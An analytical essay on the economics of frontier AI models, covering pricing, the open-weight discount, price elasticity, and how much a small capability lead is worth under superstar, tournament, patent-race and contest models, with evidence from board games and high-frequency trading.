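Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their top models. Their previous top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and the two companies cut their prices to the same level within eight days. In July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are half a point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, had the same input price and differed by $5 on output. Both companies charge far more than the sellers of weaker models, but neither gets a visible premium over the other. The theory of quality competition predicts this when the two best models are very close.

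Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Carbon, although Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* places it alongside Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of its index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's own test results, Carbon also beats Fable 5.2 on one benchmark, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

An extra point of capability therefore has no single price. At the table's token mix, GPT-6 Astra cost $20 per million tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $4, so Astra's half-point lead on FrontierCode 2.0 cost an extra $16, or $32 a point. On AutomationBench, a customer who switches from Fable 5.2 to Carbon gains 2.5 points and saves $8.

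Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100, was associated with a 3.9% higher input price on average. At that rate, a model ten points better would cost about 48% more. This pattern is consistent with value that rises exponentially with measured capability, but also with serving costs that do. The index score alone accounted for only 10% of the variation in prices, and at almost any given score, some models cost up to a hundred times as much as others.

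List prices also differ from the cost of finishing a task, as Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) notes. Developers give large discounts on repeated input, which they can store (or *cache*) instead of processing again. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens, 9 million of them repeated, and writes 200,000. The job costs $29 with GPT-6 Astra and $19.60 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 32% less, although the ordinary list prices fell by only 20%. OpenAI says the newer model also writes fewer tokens, which would lower the bill further.

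### Prices at the top fall more slowly

During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, developers of closed models rarely changed their prices. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks and open-weight models' in 10.5%. A new closed model often sold at its predecessor's price, so customers paid nothing extra for the improvement. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes that month among 374 paid models, and only ten of those changes were to closed models.

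Large cuts on closed models did come in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI's prices fell most where customers had the most alternatives. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 for input and $6 for output. It cut both prices by 80% on 30 July, and in September it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Input prices in the middle tier, Sol, fell by 60% between June and September. Prices in the top tier, Astra, fell by only 20% between September and November.

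*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar split over a longer period. Prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no steady decline. But Du counts a model as a flagship only if its input price is above $5 per million tokens. A top model drops out of the group once its price falls to $5 or below, which makes the flagship trend look flatter than it is.

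Customers have used much of the saving to buy better models. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, but OpenRouter's customers still paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025. Vercel reports that the average price per token on its gateway rose by almost 20% in May 2026 and stayed level in June. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, much less than a thousandfold, because it covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability.

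### A tenth of the price for the same score

The largest price gap in the market, between open-weight and closed models, has little to do with measured capability. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 to 90% less than closed models with the same score, so a closed model costs roughly eight to ten times as much. At a premium of 3.9% per index point, a tenfold price difference would require a lead of about 59 points, which is almost the whole distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the best model of December 2025.

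*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared the prices customers paid on OpenRouter. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and performed about 10% better. Many customers used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching all such use to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The $24.8 billion figure is very uncertain because they extrapolated it from a service that handled less than 1% of the market.

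Customers may have had good reasons to pay more. Benchmarks can miss differences that matter in practice, and a company may want customer support, worry about the privacy of its data or distrust a foreign developer. Switching also takes time. Nagle and Yue can't separate these causes. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap, and three of them have posts at companies that sell closed models.

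These findings make it risky to infer the value of a capability lead from the price of a closed model, because buyers may be paying part of the premium for a familiar American company rather than for the best model.

### How sensitive are customers to price?

Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Published estimates range from almost zero to just above one, partly because they compare different things:

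| What the researchers compared | Elasticity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All models, open and closed (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 | Whether cheaper models get more use, without separating price from quality |
| Different open-weight models and their hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55 | The same, with some adjustment for speed and for how much text a model can take in |
| Hosts of the same open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.08 | How far use moves to the cheaper host |
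| Price changes at one host, relative to others with the same model on the same day (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | The same, without lasting differences between hosts |

Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They conclude that sellers of closed models have pricing power for important work. But better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. If Anthropic's customers responded so weakly to price, the company could double all its prices and lose only 3 to 5% of its use, so it would have had no reason to make Fable 20% cheaper.

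When Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model, so that quality could no longer distort the result, the price elasticity roughly doubled. These estimates measure how readily customers switch between hosts of the same model, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those choices itself, taking price into account. Total demand for AI should respond less to price, since a customer who leaves one host usually goes to another. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect that lower prices will not increase total spending in the short run.

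Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too low for the long run, because customers need time to switch. In the standard theory, a profit-maximising seller's margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity. At 1.11, hosts would charge about ten times their costs, which is hard to believe when more than 20 companies host some of these models.

These figures don't show how many customers the leading company would lose if it raised its price by 10% and its rivals didn't. A sudden price cut, such as the one on Luna, is more informative because the model stays the same. If use grew more than fivefold after an 80% cut, OpenAI's revenue from Luna would have risen.

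### Is the premium profit, or does it cover costs?

The leader earns rent only if its price exceeds the combined cost of serving and developing the model. Prices of open-weight models give a rough idea of serving costs, because anyone with enough chips can host these models and competition keeps margins down. If closed models cost the same to serve, five sixths of the sixfold price found by Nagle and Yue would be above serving cost. The best closed models may be larger and more expensive to run, which would make the margin smaller.

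Luna's first price cut came 34 days after launch. If the new price covered the cost of serving the model, the original price was at least five times that cost. OpenAI may instead have been selling below cost to win customers. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task. That suggests competition forced the price down, whether or not costs had fallen. OpenAI attributes the September cuts on Sol and Luna to more efficient inference and caching. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted by asator, say that smaller models and better hardware lower the cost of serving a given level of capability, and that competition leads providers to pass the savings on to customers.

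Du argues that the high price of early reasoning models came from market power. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek soon offered its R1 model for $0.55. Du writes that no company could profitably sell reasoning at that price if it were inherently expensive. This argument assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run.

A developer has already spent the money on training by the time it sets a price, so a higher training bill doesn't let it charge more than the limit set by the next best model. Over several generations, though, the premium has to pay for training or the developer will stop training new models. Suppose a company earns $2 above serving cost on each of a billion tasks a year, and training cost $1.5 billion. Before other costs, the company makes $500 million if the premium lasts a full year, but loses $500 million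 if a rival catches up and ends the premium after six months.

Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price, or about 35% higher for double the training cost. That would put the exponent just below the 0.5 row in the earlier table of value exponents. But with so few models, the data are also compatible with almost no relationship or with one twice as strong. Models that cost more to train are often more expensive to run as well, so part of the higher price may only cover that expense.

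Some of the premium may also end up with suppliers. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. An AI developer that rents scarce chips from companies with few competitors may charge its customers a high price and pay much of it to those companies.

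## When does a slightly better performer take most of the reward?

In ordinary competition on quality, a small lead earns a small reward, because customers will pay at most $2 more for a model worth $2 more per task. But some rewards don't depend on the size of the lead. A slightly better singer can outsell everyone else, a candidate who is barely ahead gets the whole promotion, and an inventor who files a day earlier gets the patent. These outcomes arise under different conditions, and AI companies meet only some of them.

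### One seller can serve everyone

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn much more than others who are nearly as good, using two conditions. Listeners must prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and the performer must be able to reach a much larger audience at little extra cost, as a singer can with recordings.

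Suppose each listener would pay 10 cents more for the best singer's recording than for the second best, and copies cost almost nothing to make. The second-best singer cuts her price nearly to zero, and the best singer sells to everyone for just under 10 cents. With 10 million listeners, the best singer earns almost $1 million and the runner-up earns nothing. If patients would also pay 10 cents extra for a better surgeon, a surgeon who can operate on 300 of them a year earns $30 from being better. If the singer's audience grows tenfold, so does her reward, even though her voice hasn't improved.

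Economists dispute how general this is. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that superstars can emerge without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, reports no agreement on how success in the arts relates to talent. In his own 1985 theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with friends. A star may then be no more talented than many unknown performers, so high earnings don't prove even a small lead in quality.

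AI models fit Rosen's theory only partly. A developer can sell the same model to the whole world, but every answer uses compute, and ten times as many customers need roughly ten times as many chips. Like a surgeon, a company that is short of chips can serve only a limited number of customers. Many customers are also happy with less than the best model, as the heavy use of weaker models on OpenRouter shows.

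### Pay that follows rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, study employers who pay workers by rank instead of output. For example, two workers compete for a promotion, and the one who produces more gets it. Output depends on both effort and luck. If the workers don't mind risk, paying by rank can produce the same efficient level of effort as paying by output.

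Their theory also explains why the prize may be much larger than any difference between the workers. If two equally good workers try equally hard for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, luck may still change each one's output by a random amount, here with a standard deviation of $10,000. An extra $1,000 of output then raises a worker's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. For that increase to be worth $1,000 to the worker, the prize has to be about $35,000. If the standard deviation doubles, the prize has to be about $71,000.

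Some buyers of AI may also pay for rank. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best on some measure. Even if all models are approaching the same ceiling, the one with the most compute may always be slightly ahead and win every contract. But they add that rank often depends on chance as well as performance, and then only the expected reward matters in advance.

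That randomness depends on how well the buyer can tell the models apart. Suppose one model answers 72% of questions of some kind correctly and another answers 70%, with independent errors. If a coin toss settles ties, the better model wins about 62% of the time on a test of 100 questions and 99.9% of the time on a test of 10,000. A buyer who relies on the shorter test gives the whole contract to the weaker model more than a third of the time.

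### Followers who give up

A competitor with a small lead can also win because its rival drops out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that this can happen even when the rival still has a good chance of making the discovery first.

In a hypothetical patent race, the patent is worth $100 million and research costs each firm $30 million a year. The first year only builds up knowledge. After that, a firm has a 50% chance each year of making the discovery, and two firms that make it in the same year split the prize. A firm working alone has an expected profit of $10 million. Two firms that start together and never quit each have an expected loss of $20 million.

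Now suppose that firm one starts a day before firm two. After eight months of work, a firm has spent $20 million, which it can't get back by quitting. It has another $10 million to spend before its first real chance of success, and if it continues from this point against an equal rival, it would break even. Firm one reaches this point a day before firm two, and from then on it will continue whatever firm two does. Firm two is still a day short, so it would lose a little by continuing and quits. Firm two can foresee this at the start, so it never begins.

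In the model that Fudenberg and colleagues use, the chance of discovery rises smoothly with experience, and the head start can be as small as one likes. The result depends on two conditions:

- The race must be profitable for one firm but not for two. If both can make money by staying in until the end, neither has a reason to leave.
- The follower must have no way to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues call overtaking "leapfrogging", and by this they mean pulling ahead in accumulated knowledge, which is different from being lucky and making the discovery first.

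They then relax the second condition. In one version, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final product. A follower that makes it first becomes the favourite, so the follower may have reason to stay in the race until one of them succeeds. In another version, each firm learns about its rival's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader can respond. Close rivals then compete hard, and one drops out only if the other gets far enough ahead. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again gives up at once.

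The leading AI developers look more like the close rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models within a few points of each other on general indexes, and a new release can change the order. They also keep much of their research secret, which in this theory would encourage followers to keep competing. Demand for AI has been growing fast, so more than one of them may be able to profit.

### How decisive is a contest?

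To compare these cases, economists use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns rivals' relative strength into each one's chance of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied companies and lobbyists competing for government favours. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The power m is the contest's *decisiveness*. At m = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each side holds as many tickets as it has strength. As m rises, even a small advantage becomes close to certain victory:

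| Advantage in strength | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 52% | 73% |
| 10% | 51% | 52% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 100% (twice as strong) | 59% | 67% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So whether a slight lead wins most of the reward depends on the size of m. No general law gives a value for m, and it may be quite different for a coding contract than for a scientific discovery.

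Repetition can make a contest more decisive. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds, and a 99.9% chance over 1,001. When the advantage is small, playing n rounds multiplies m by roughly 0.8 times the square root of n, so 101 rounds with m = 1 have about the same effect as one round with m = 8.

Adding rounds helps the stronger side take most of the reward only if a single prize goes to whoever wins the most rounds. If each round has its own prize, a side with a 55% chance of winning each round can expect 55% of the prizes. More rounds make its share more predictable but no larger. A company that wins 55% of a thousand separate contracts has a small advantage in revenue. If one customer instead tested both companies' models on a thousand tasks and gave all the work to the winner, the same company might win nearly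 every time.

Jack Hirshleifer, another economist who studied conflict, compared Tullock's formula with one that depends on the difference between the two strengths:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

Here k sets how much each unit of difference matters. The two formulas can agree about a particular contest and still disagree about what happens when both sides grow:

| Strengths | Chance for the stronger side, ratio formula (m = 1) | Chance for the stronger side, difference formula (k = 0.1) |
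|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 73% |
| 10 against 0 | 100% | 73% |

Suppose one side leads by 1 unit of strength, and then both sides become ten times as strong. Each side's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio formula, but the leader's chance rises under the difference formula because its lead has grown to 10 units. The difference formula also gives a side with no strength some chance of winning, perhaps because the stronger side may make a mistake.

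Logarithmic returns connect the two formulas. If capability is a constant h times the natural logarithm of compute, then a difference in capability depends only on the ratio of compute. Substituting this into the difference formula gives the ratio formula for compute, with m = kh. Two rivals that increase their compute by the same factor therefore keep the same odds of winning.

### Compute and winning at board games

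Researchers have measured m for compute in board games, where the winner is clear and programs can play each other millions of times. The Elo system, which chess players also use, gives each player a rating. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a win as one and a draw as half. This follows from the same difference formula, with ratings as the strengths. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, the expected score follows Tullock's ratio formula applied to compute.

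Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero method. Jones saved them at different points in training and had every saved version play every other 1,024 times. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarises this as a player with twice its opponent's compute winning about two thirds of games.

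Tullock's formula gives exactly two thirds at m = 1, and Jones describes a simple model that would explain this result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player that draws twice as many numbers as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Jones suggests that each program may have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program with the better strategy wins. He treats the agreement as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

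Neumann and Gros tested two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that compute mattered less. They also calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's results, which is slightly above the value for a two-thirds win rate:

| Game | Decisiveness m for training compute | Expected score with 2 times the compute | Expected score with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
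| Jones's random-number model | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex (Jones's data) | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is different. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. Twice the compute gave a player a clear advantage in all three games but far from guaranteed a win. For a player with twice the compute to win 90% of the time, m would have to be about 3.2.

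These systems were tiny. Jones trained all of them with about 500 hours of computation on ordinary gaming graphics cards, and the largest boards were nine squares wide. A game also has fixed rules and an opponent to beat, while a company that uses AI to write software may only want the software to work. The exponents measure how compute affects winning in these games, and we have no reason to expect the same numbers in business.

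Two other findings may carry over better. First, the advantage disappears near perfect play. In Connect Four and Pentago, Elo stopped rising with the logarithm of compute once programs came close to the best possible strategy. Second, Jones found that programs could trade training compute for compute used during the game. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search before each move to play equally well, and one with half its rival's training compute could make up the difference by searching about 2.3 times as much. So a small lead in training helps to win only if the rival can't or won't use more compute for inference.

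The value of a lead also depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world's best human chess players. A better chess engine is therefore hardly more likely to beat a person, but it may still win more often against another engine. Similarly, a small lead may help a trading firm that competes with other firms' AI, but it adds little for a school that wants an AI tutor to play chess with its pupils.

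### Races won by millionths of a second

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, and a tiny lead can be valuable because only the fastest gets paid. If share prices jump in Chicago, offers to sell related shares in London may stay at the old price for an instant. Traders race to buy at the old price while the sellers race to cancel. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*.

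Ordinary trading records omit the losers of these races because a failed order doesn't change the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, for 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
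| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Value that only a tenth of races exceed | about £7 |
| Races won by the top three firms | about 55% |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | about 22% |
| Estimated total for the world's stock markets | about $5 billion a year |

A trader who arrives ten millionths of a second late may get nothing. The size of the winner's reward depends on how far the old price is from the new one and how many shares are on offer, so a firm that is twice as fast as its rival wins the same £2 as a firm that is barely faster.

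There are 537 races a day for each of 100 shares, so the prizes add up to roughly £107,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits are 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Worldwide race profits are about an eighth of OpenAI's annual revenue run rate in August 2026. A slightly better AI trading system might win more of these races, but it couldn't earn more from them than the mispriced offers are worth.

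A firm can win a race without having a lead. If several firms saw the news at the same moment and used identical equipment, the exchange would still process one order first, and that firm would get the prize. In about 4% of the measured races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. The top three firms won 55% of races, but they also accounted for about 66% of the losses, because they took part so often.

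A small disadvantage in speed is more serious for firms outside the top six. They made only about 20% of the trades that took advantage of old prices, but they had posted about 58% of the offers taken in those trades, so being slightly slow means repeatedly losing money to faster firms.

These prizes exist because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. An exchange could instead collect all orders over a short interval and process them together, which economists call a frequent batch auction. A lead of a few millionths of a second would then rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. How much of the reward a small lead wins therefore depends on the contest's rules, which people can change. A government that finds two AI models almost equally good can likewise split its contract between them.

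Other kinds of trading reward small advantages more proportionately. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who said the firm was right 50.75% of the time. A trader with that record has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal and independent bets at even odds. But the expected profit is only 1.5% of the money staked, so making a large profit requires large stakes.

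### When only the first solution counts

As with a patent, most of the credit for a mathematical proof goes to whoever finds it first. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran several models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as part of its FrontierMath project. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and the rival models solved none.

Astra produced 100% of the solutions in that run, but that doesn't mean it was far ahead. It solved 2 of 68 problems, or 2.9%, and a model with the same ability would fail on all 68 about 13% of the time. If Astra and a single rival were equally good, and each of the two problems was solved by only one of them, Astra would solve both a quarter of the time. The results make it more likely that Astra is better at such problems, but they don't establish by how much. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from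 about 0.4% to 10%.

The two solutions show that Astra can solve some problems that were still open, which matters far more than an average score to anyone who needs one of those proofs. But a rival that improves next month still has 66 problems to try. When there are many separate prizes, the leader can take every prize that can be won today without preventing others from winning later.

Being first determines who gets the reward for a solution, but the size of that reward is also unclear. Many open problems have no commercial use, and the company whose model finds a proof may receive only publicity. A new drug or material could be worth much more, and a patent would let the company keep some of that value.

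The draft paper *The Power Game* contrasts prizes that one developer wins once with services that developers sell repeatedly. In its model, a developer's chance of winning a one-time prize is the Tullock formula with m = 1, where each side's strength is the value its model can produce. Repeated services sell under price competition, so the leader earns only the difference in value and the rival earns nothing. Suppose the leader's model can produce 1% more value:

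| $100 million of value | Leader's expected income | Rival's expected income |
|---|---|---|
| One-time prize | $50.25 million | $49.75 million |
| Repeated sales under price competition | about $1 million | $0 |

In repeated sales, the leader takes the entire reward, but it is small. The one-time prize is large, but a small lead barely affects who wins it. A small lead is worth a lot only if the contest has both a large prize and a high m. The draft assumes that m is 1 here and offers no data to support that value.

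### Spending the prize away

A company that wins a large prize may not keep much of it, because rivals spend money to improve their chances. If two equal rivals compete for a prize V and their strengths are proportional to what they spend, then under Tullock's formula each does best by spending mV/4. Together they spend mV/2, which is half the prize at m = 1 and all of it at m = 2. More rivals spend more in total. At m = 1, three equal rivals together spend two thirds of the prize, and six spend five sixths.

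A small advantage helps, but a more decisive contest also leads both sides to spend more. In the next table, two companies compete for $100 million, and each dollar the leader spends is 10% more effective than the rival's. Both end up spending the same amount:

| Decisiveness m | Leader's chance of winning | Spending by each company | Leader's expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
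| 0.5 | 51% | $12 million | $39 million | $36 million |
| 1 | 52% | $25 million | $27 million | $23 million |
| 1.5 | 54% | $37 million | $16 million | $9 million |

As m rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the leader goes from earning slightly more than its rival to earning almost twice as much, but its own profit falls by more than half. Both companies, including the one more likely to win, would be better off in a less decisive contest.

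High-frequency trading firms have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables and property next to exchanges to save tiny amounts of time. If every firm speeds up by the same amount, the same firms win the same £2 prizes, and all of them have higher costs. Aquilina and colleagues describe earlier research that calls this a socially wasteful arms race. AI differs because the models developers build to compete can also be useful to customers, so society may gain from the spending even if the developers lose money on it.

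Some of what rivals spend goes to their suppliers. In *The Power Game*, AI developers compete for a fixed amount of compute that could otherwise serve households. Households always spend the same total on AI services, so when developers use more compute for training, the price of the rest goes up. Compared with no training, the price is twice as high if training takes half of all compute and ten times as high if it takes 90%.

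Say households spend $10 billion a year. Developers spend $10 billion on training in the first case and $90 billion in the second. They pay nine times as much for 1.8 times the compute, and most of the increase goes to the owners of the chips. Neither developer can safely stop, because at equal capability a small amount of extra training always brings in more income than it costs. Assuming a fixed supply is too strict over several years, since high prices encourage manufacturers to make more chips and cloud companies to build more data centres. Extra supply would lower the price of compute, but rivals with equal access to it would still gain no lead over each other.

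## Does a small lead last, and can it feed on itself?

Ignoring interest, a lead is worth the extra income it brings in per year times the number of years it lasts, plus whatever it adds to the company's next lead. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year more than it would if a rival had an equally good model. If the rival catches up after seven weeks, the lead brings in about $1.3 billion. If the extra income instead falls steadily to zero over those seven weeks as rivals close the gap, the total is about $0.7 billion.

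### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI measured how long each model held the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

But a company doesn't lose its lead when it overtakes its own model. When GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro at the top, anyone who wanted the best model still had to buy it from OpenAI. The table groups the record-setting models listed by Epoch AI by company:

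| Company in front | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
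| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

Anthropic then retook the lead with Claude Fable 5. The median company lead is about 11 weeks, which would be worth $2.1 billion at the same premium. OpenAI led 80% of the time, and its longest lead would have been worth $5.9 billion.

Many of these leads were too small for customers to notice. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, so Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 with a lead of only 0.3 points, far inside the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would make several leads last moderately longer. The size of a lead also depends on the index. Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company, on the Artificial Analysis index.

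Large leads have shrunk quickly too. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points five weeks later, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within one point after ten weeks, though OpenAI was still in first place.

The lead has continued to change hands since June. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4, compared with nine in the data up to June. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 beat both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on many benchmarks soon after Google's models set the standard. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, Astra 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 56.3%, so a single release moved Anthropic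 from last of these three companies to first.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that has lost its lead over its closest rival may still offer capabilities that open-weight models lack, and that advantage has lasted longer than the lead over the rival. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

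The four-month figure comes from a lenient test that counts an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average rises to six months. The average gap in capability was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

Open-weight models fall further behind closed models every day until a new release narrows the lag. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's list was GLM-5.2, and closed models had passed its score almost eight months earlier. Kimi K3 came out the next day and reduced the lag to a little over four months. A comparison made on a release day therefore makes open-weight developers look closer than they usually are.

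The average may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers put more effort into improving scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best work. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, and according to Epoch AI they have been four to 14 months behind the US since 2023, with an average of seven.

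### When one lead helps to win the next

A seven-week lead could be worth much more than seven weeks of extra income if it helps the company stay ahead afterwards. Suppose each lead is worth V on its own and helps to create another worth r times as much. If r is below 1, the whole series is worth

V(1 + r + r² + ...) = V / (1 − r)

If V is $1.3 billion, the total is $2.6 billion when r is 0.5 and $13 billion when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of customers or chips. A lead might feed on itself through revenue, data or research.

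### Revenue that buys compute

A company with a better model may earn more and spend the money on compute for the next one. Let revenue be proportional to compute raised to the value exponent b, and suppose that both companies spend the same share of their revenue on the next generation. A compute ratio of R then becomes R^b:

| Value exponent b | Compute ratio now | Next generation | Second generation | Third generation |
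|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

So revenue amplifies a lead only if b is above 1. Below that, the leader still earns more, but not enough to keep its advantage in compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find the same threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which examines whether AI progress can keep speeding up without outside help. In their model, more training compute raises capability, which raises income, which is used to buy more compute. This loop can sustain acceleration by itself if 1% more training compute eventually raises income by more than 1%, that is, if b is above 1. They point out that the loop can work inside a single company long before it affects the whole economy.

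The estimates of b discussed so far range from about 0.065 for paid translators to about 2 for work that models do alone. They are too far apart, and measure too many different things, for us to tell which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

Investors can also weaken the connection between revenue and compute. If they expect a follower to do well, they may give it enough money to match the leader's spending. In the earlier example of two sellers whose customers value quality differently, the leader collects four fifths of all income above serving costs, however small its lead. If the companies had no other money for training, the leader's next budget would be four times the follower's. But a tiny lead produces very little income to divide, so a modest investment in the follower would cancel the advantage.

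### Users who supply data

Users show a developer what they ask, which answers they reject and how they correct its model's code. A better model attracts more users, and if the developer can learn from their data, that data helps improve the next model. Customers who stay with a familiar product may keep supplying data even after a rival catches up.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this loop among competing developers. Customers have different tastes but tend to prefer cheaper and more capable models. At equal prices, each developer's market share is proportional to K^θ, where K is its stock of capability and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and Zhang choose θ = 2.5. At that value, a developer with 10% more capability than each of three equal rivals gets about 30% of the market instead of 25%.

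A developer can therefore lose customers because a rival's model has improved, even if its own is as good as before. Zhang and Zhang treat this as a form of depreciation and approximate the yearly rate by

δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

Here g is the growth rate of the frontier, and the gap is the developer's distance behind the leader, which is zero for the leader. The paper sets δ₀, which covers ordinary wear on servers and software, at 8%, and δ₁ at about 2.8. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, a leader that stops improving loses another 28% of its model's value each year, so a leader has to keep investing to stay where it is.

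Zhang and Zhang also claim that a rival's progress always reduces what a developer gains from a little more capability, but their proof covers only developers with less than half the market. In their formula, this gain is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the developer's market share. If a rival's progress cuts that share from 70% to 60%, the gain rises, because s(1 − s) goes from 0.21 to 0.24. A dominant company would then have more reason to improve its model, which could help it defend its lead.

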